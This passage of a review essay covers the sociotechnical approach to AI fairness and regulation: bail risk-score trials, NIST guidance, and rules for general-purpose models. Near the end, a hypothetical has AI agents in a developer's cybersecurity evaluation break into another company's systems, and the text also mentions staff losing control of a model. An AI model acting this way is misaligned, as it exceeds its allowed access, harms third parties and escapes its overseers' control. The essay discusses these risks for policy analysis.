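The 2019 paper dealt with models that make one kind of prediction, but researchers who study language models still cite it, sometimes only in passing. One example is Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). Alignment is the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann argues that people cannot agree on a fixed target for alignment, that no general method can guarantee a system meets one, and that even aligned systems could harm society once they interact. Großmann cites the 2019 paper once, to support the statement that technical components "cannot be understood independently of the social systems" around them. Großmann does not discuss the traps, and the argument does not depend on the citation.

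Other studies support the argument. Ensign and colleagues modeled police patrols that go wherever software predicts crime. Officers observe more crime where they patrol, and the software learns from those observations and sends still more officers to the same area. This can happen even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Shen and colleagues built organizations out of language models trained to follow Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The organizations met business goals more effectively than single models did but scored worse on the constitution's ethical principles.

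Großmann's conclusion about alignment has the same form as the 2019 charge of a "category error" about fairness. In both cases, the criticism is that people look in the model for a property that only a larger system can have. Shen's experiment supports testing models in groups, but its larger system consists entirely of software, so the result is weaker evidence about systems that include people such as judges or nurses. Großmann also acknowledges that none of the experiments on groups of agents established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

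A large citation count can show that a paper is well known, but not that researchers have changed how they work. It gives Großmann's single sentence the same weight as Green and Viljoen's sustained argument. It also includes the bibliography entry in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a paper on deliberately trying to make models misbehave. And it leaves out anyone who learned the idea from a colleague or a policy brief.

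In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) reaches a similar position by starting instead from measurement theory and the idea that an instrument helps create what it measures. Johnson argues that evaluators should treat generative AI as a sociotechnical system that includes machines, institutions and people. The thesis introduces a benchmark that asks a model questions from the World Values Survey and compares the probabilities of its answers with the spread of answers in each country. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands.

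Small changes of wording, such as asking how "unimportant" religion is instead of how "important", can change a model's answers, so Johnson averages over several versions of each question. The benchmark shows whose values a model's answers resemble, which is more informative than a single score for "good values". But it measures only the model's output, and finding out how those answers affect readers would take a separate study.

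### American policy documents

In the United States, the term "socio-technical" entered official guidance through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. FedScoop, a government technology news site, described *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) as the first NIST document to treat AI systems consistently as socio-technical. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from human bias and from systemic bias, meaning institutional practices that favour some groups even if nobody intends it. They argue that developers and researchers had concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked human and systemic bias.

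Much of the advice resembles the 2019 checklist. Schwartz and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism" and want organizations to consider whether technology can solve the problem at all. One control they describe is to write down the real-world value expected of a system and review it. They also explain why equal results for groups may not satisfy the law. If disabled and non-disabled applicants get the same average score on a hiring test, comparing averages will not reveal that one applicant failed because the test requires a mouse she cannot use. American disability law may still require the employer to change the procedure for her.

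Schwartz and colleagues cite thirteen works together for the shift to a socio-technical view. The guidance therefore reflects a body of literature, and its resemblance to the 2019 paper does not make that paper the source.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* followed in January 2023. It says that AI systems are "inherently socio-technical in nature" and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organization following it sets responsibilities for the whole process, then studies a particular system's setting, assesses its risks and deals with them. The framework and the 2022 report are both voluntary, and the report says it creates no legal duty or defence. Both remain available, but a notice on NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an extract from the framework, says a revised version is in progress.

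The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who wrote the 2019 paper with four others, helped to write the Blueprint while working in the White House science office. He is the most direct personal link between that paper and federal policy. The Blueprint's recommendations include testing systems before using them and offering people a human alternative, but it never had the force of law. Chen and Metcalf observe that it doesn't define "sociotechnical", and suggest that its writers wanted to advance the principles without doing so.

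Chen and Metcalf's brief comes from an institute where Selbst worked. They thank danah boyd for comments on a draft, and they cite the 2019 paper when they tell policymakers to take account of the "non-technical" parts of a system. The brief's companion, *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, calls on governments to stop using AI that has not proved effective in practice, and to ban it from welfare decisions and the criminal legal system however accurate it is. This goes further than Selbst and his co-authors, who only asked designers to consider whether a risk score was appropriate.

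Oduro and Kneese do not cite Selbst in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, also issued by Data & Society in May 2024. They want federal agencies to hire social scientists without also requiring technical training, and to buy AI only from vendors that have studied how their systems work in society. They also quote a March 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. Under the memo, agencies had to document an AI system's purpose and expected benefit. If they could not quantify the benefit, their analysis had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, which turned the question about solutionism into an instruction to government departments.

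In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the memo, and that April it replaced the memo. The new version still requires impact assessments for high-impact uses of AI.

### Whether the word changes practice

An organization can call its systems sociotechnical without changing how it works. Chen and Metcalf complain that companies and officials use the word so loosely that it loses its value, and that some technologists arguably use it to set aside social problems they regard as somebody else's job. The word was also harder to adopt in binding law than in voluntary guidance. Chen and Metcalf describe how two committees of the European Parliament proposed that standards under the EU's AI Act should cover "sociotechnical aspects" of a system as well as risks to rights and the environment. The proposal failed, and the final text refers to technical standards.

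Good intentions in a statute may not be enough either. In 2016, Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid to record their visits electronically. Under the law, the system was supposed to be "minimally burdensome", but federal agencies gave the states little guidance on what this meant. Many aides ended up with apps that tracked their location and divided their work into discrete tasks, which suited neither the job nor the aides. Chen and Metcalf take the case from interviews and other field research by their colleague Alexandra Mateescu, which can show how the burden arose but not how common it was.

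Field research has also found things that developers missed. Elish and Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a machine learning system that helps staff at Duke University's hospital detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its designers had thought carefully about doctors' authority, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using the system and interpreting its results. They had to invent new ways of communicating to make it useful. The hospital needed to train and support them, but an accuracy test would not have revealed their work.

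This is evidence that studying the wider system can be useful, but it does not show whether requiring such study changes decisions. Canada already required government agencies to complete a questionnaire when Watkins and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was too little evidence to say how, or whether, algorithmic impact assessments would work. The research they cite on older kinds of assessment is not encouraging. It found that the American environmental process helped development projects go ahead, and that World Bank assessments made harmful projects look environmentally sound. Officials had completed the assessments in those cases, so a count of finished documents would have suggested success. A better test is whether organizations changed or abandoned designs because of what an assessment found.

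## Whether a model can be judged apart from its use

People who defend formal measures of fairness point first to how badly courts can decide without them. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped prove in 2016 that fairness conditions conflict, says that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people before trial while jailing low-risk ones, so even a flawed risk score could be an improvement.

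Bias may also be easier to find in a model than in a person. A judge who detains more black defendants can give a respectable reason each time and may not know the real one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that investigators can examine a model more thoroughly because they can find out which outcome the developers chose to predict and what data they used, then change one fact about a defendant and run the model again. This works only if developers keep records and hand them over, so the argument also supports the record-keeping that Selbst wants from impact assessments.

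Writing down a definition forces people to state what they want. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) count this among the ways computing can help reformers, along with measuring a problem and proving that a technical fix cannot work. For example, the theorems behind the COMPAS dispute showed that nobody could avoid choosing between definitions. Selbst and his co-authors relied on those theorems when they described the formalism trap, so their case against formal definitions partly depends on formal work.

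### Simulated gains and real judges

The most impressive evidence for using predictions in bail decisions comes from a simulation. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of several hundred thousand arrests in New York City, where judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. They estimated that if a model had chosen whom to jail, the city could have cut missed appearances by up to about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people without increasing missed appearances. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

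Such claims are hard to check because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and his co-authors could partly solve this because cases reached strict and lenient judges more or less at random. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and let the model "jail" the riskiest of them until its jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. Court records showed what everyone who remained had done, and the model's choices led to fewer missed appearances than the stricter judges' choices. But the simulation assumes that the model decides whom to jail, while in a real court the judge decides and can ignore the model's score.

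In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After allowing for regional trends, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention. Because the study compares periods before and after the law, it cannot fully separate the effect of the scores from the effects of other changes.

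Albright isolates one of those changes. Kentucky judges already saw each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011, when they also began to receive recommendations. Albright finds that the recommendations affected bail decisions independently of the predictions. Someone who tested only the predictions' accuracy would have missed this effect.

A randomized trial gives stronger evidence, since cases with and without a score should otherwise be alike. The first field trial of AI risk scores in judicial decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026). Between 2017 and 2019, the officials who decide on bail there received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of cases. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the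 scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a clerk numbered the cases in sequence, which kept prosecutors from choosing a case's group.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. For defendants who scored 5 out of 6 on the risk of new crime, they imposed no cash bail in 45% of cases when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group engaged in new criminal activity. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

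Danser and her co-authors offer two explanations, which they call guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Testing the software on local records could have revealed this fault. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it. If so, even perfect predictions would have helped little.

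*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from the same trial and found that the PSA did not significantly reduce mistaken bail decisions. Following the tool automatically would have been worse, mainly by imposing bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. This result is less favourable to algorithms than the New York simulation, but the PSA is a simple points system, unlike the New York model. The evidence may also depend heavily on one judge, since *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova and colleagues, 2025) studied other bail cases and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

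*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that several of the Dane County researchers ran in four Utah counties. Utah judges made the first bail decision from written files, without a hearing. The PSA scores work the same way everywhere, but each place has its own formula for recommendations. The percentages below come from the two trials' published counts, using the interim data for Dane County.

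| | Dane County | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First arrests analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Tool did not recommend simple release | 36% | 35% |
| Cash bail, judge without the tool | 25% | 82% |
| Cash bail, judge with the tool | 26% | 76% |

The tool was about equally strict in both places, but it was harsher than the judges in Dane County and far more lenient than the judges in Utah, so nobody could have worked out its effect on a court from the scores alone. The Utah judges also resisted it. They required cash bail from about 80% of the defendants the tool would have released when they had no recommendation, and from about 72% when they had one.

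Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. Imai and his co-authors assigned numbers to the harm of a new crime, of bail and of needless detention, then varied them. In general, the more harm they assigned to bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked. They also propose replacing risk scores with a "triage score", which would take into account what happens under each decision the judge could make. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released, and bail would lower the first one's chance to 10% but leave the second one's unchanged. A triage score would distinguish between them, while a risk score would not. Nobody has built a triage score for a court yet, but the proposal shows that a formal method can cover some of what Selbst and his co-authors say such methods leave out.

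### A model with no single use

A bail tool is built for one task, so researchers know which court and which decisions to study. Selbst has recently turned to models with no set task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares task-specific AI, which developers train to make one defined kind of prediction, with general-purpose AI, which they train without an end task in mind. A language model, for example, learns by predicting missing words, and other people then adapt it to their own purposes.

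Wang and her co-authors see four differences that matter for regulation. The first is that tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening raise similar worries about discrimination and secrecy, so one set of rules can cover them all, whereas the uses of a general-purpose model pose dangers that have little in common. Such a model can write children's stories, draft contracts or produce computer code. These uses share only technical features, such as the size of the model, and rules based on those features are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

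General-purpose models are also harder to test. A bank knows what its lending model is for and what inputs to expect. It can check the model against past loans kept out of the training data, and another evaluator can repeat the test. The usual tests of a language model measure general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that do not resemble the work people give it. Its behaviour can also change greatly after a customer adapts it. Wang and her co-authors therefore think that anyone who evaluates a foundation model in isolation (the base model that others build on) almost unavoidably falls into the framing trap, because the people and institutions around the model differ with every use.

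The third difference is that general-purpose AI raises legal questions about copyright, defamation and weapons that seldom came up with task-specific tools, and each field has its own law and experts. The fourth is that more companies take part in making the final product. One trains the model, another adapts it, and a third builds it into an application. The company that trained the model may be unable to foresee a harm, and a court may be unable to separate each company's contribution to it. Wang and her co-authors still do not excuse the original developers, who control what they release and are so few that most other companies depend on them.

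They therefore conclude that regulators should normally write rules about uses and consequences. They are wary of technical proxies, measurable properties that stand in for risk in a law. The most common is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot that took little compute to train and catch a harmless climate model. Companies can also design around such rules. When the European Union regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky.

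An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute takes a similar view of safety. It compares the focus on models with the response to Hurricane Katrina. The authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences after the hurricane, although depleted public services had also contributed to the disaster, along with the broken levee. The essay argues that organizations deploying AI should assess the risks of particular uses, with help from outside experts.

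### When a technical proxy is justified

Wang and her co-authors do not reject technical proxies altogether. They would allow them when three conditions hold:

1. rules about uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question;
2. the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
3. the benefits of the rule exceed its harms.

They suggest that catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced AI, may qualify. They compare these risks to a nuclear accident, after which it is too late to write rules. They and supporters of compute thresholds therefore both accept that a government may sometimes regulate a model before anyone has misused it, so their disagreement is much narrower than it first appears.

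But the conditions are hard to apply together. Wang and her co-authors want the risk to be based on evidence, yet they also explain that catastrophic risks have little or no history from which to estimate a probability. A regulator who waits for good evidence may lose the chance to act early, which was the reason for considering a proxy.

Even for biological weapons, Wang and her co-authors prefer to look beyond the model at the whole "risk chain", the steps by which an intention turns into harm. A person has to form a harmful idea, turn it into biological data and then into a living organism, and grow, test and release it. Some steps require knowledge, and others require materials, equipment and money. Wang and her co-authors ask regulators to identify these obstacles, find out which of them existing laws depend on, and consider whether AI weakens them.

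AI could weaken the physical obstacles to a biological attack by combining several steps into one, finding substitutes for controlled materials, or making the work faster and cheaper. If a model mainly spreads knowledge, controls on materials and laboratories may still work, and screening orders for biological materials could do more good than limiting the model. If the model helps people get around the material controls, those controls have to change. The method helps identify where a government can still stop an attack. It is less useful for cyberattacks, which need no pathogen or laboratory, so fewer physical obstacles remain once someone has a capable model.

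### The case for acting at the source

Supporters of rules for developers point out that some dangers arise before a model has any customers. Someone could steal it, or the company's own staff could lose control of it during testing. A few companies build the most capable models, which makes these companies easier to supervise than the millions of people and businesses that use the models. Users also have limited power to fix a problem. A hospital can tell its staff not to use a chatbot for diagnosis, but it cannot remove a dangerous ability from the underlying model or inspect the training records.

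Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that early intervention is most valuable when harm cannot be undone or happens too fast for anyone to respond. Like Selbst and his co-authors in the tumour case, they also ask who could prevent the harm most cheaply. This is not always the developer. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the developer, the company offering the chatbot, the platform that spreads the advice and the user could each have done something to prevent harm. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that rules applied far from the final use are imprecise. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, can hold back medical research as well as weapons development.

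Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as an initial filter that regulators can use to decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to measure, and a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test what the model will do. Heim and Koessler do not think compute should determine by itself which precautions a company has to take. If a threshold is used only as a filter, applying it to a climate model causes some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and it could happen as better training methods reduce the compute such a model needs.

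California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that also covers models they use only internally. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns.

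New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

Both laws use technical criteria to decide whom to regulate, but many of their requirements concern how a company is run. It has to assign responsibilities, notice when something goes wrong and tell the state. Such duties fit Selbst's approach, but his warning about legal managerialism also applies to them, since each company writes the framework by which others will judge it. Much less of either law concerns the hospital or school that later uses the model. To regulate that use, a state needs something like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which deals with discrimination by automated decision systems. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media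 call both this law and SB 53 landmark AI legislation, although the two address entirely different problems.

### Two hypothetical cases

A government institute might let a new model attack a simulated company network and find that it breaks in every time, although earlier models never did. This tests the foundation model largely in isolation, which Wang and her co-authors advise against, but the institute would learn something that a regulator needs to know.

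The institute's test establishes what the model can do, but not how much damage it would do in practice. Suppose the institute ran the test with the safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A company with alert security staff might still stop the model, and a customer would normally have to get past the safeguards first. The likely harm depends on who obtains the model and whom they attack.

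Suppose that AI agents in a developer's own cybersecurity evaluation break into another company's systems. No rule about customers' uses would apply, because the agents are not working for a customer. The developer is best placed to prevent the break-in, which supports placing duties on developers. But people chose the agents' task, access and supervision, so a study of the model alone could not explain the failure, which would belong to a sociotechnical system inside the developer.

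The two sides still differ on whether a danger is present wherever the model is used. Unfair detention depends mostly on the setting, since lenient officials in Wisconsin and harsh judges in Utah used the same PSA. The ability to break into a network depends on it much less, because anyone who obtains the model without its safeguards also obtains that ability, though the damage still depends on the target's defences. The two sides also differ on who can act in time. A court can try out a score, record what its judges do and drop the score if it does not help. If an AI agent can cause harm during its own evaluation, the developer may be the only one able to act beforehand, and a regulator who wants to influence what the developer does needs rules in place before the evaluation starts.
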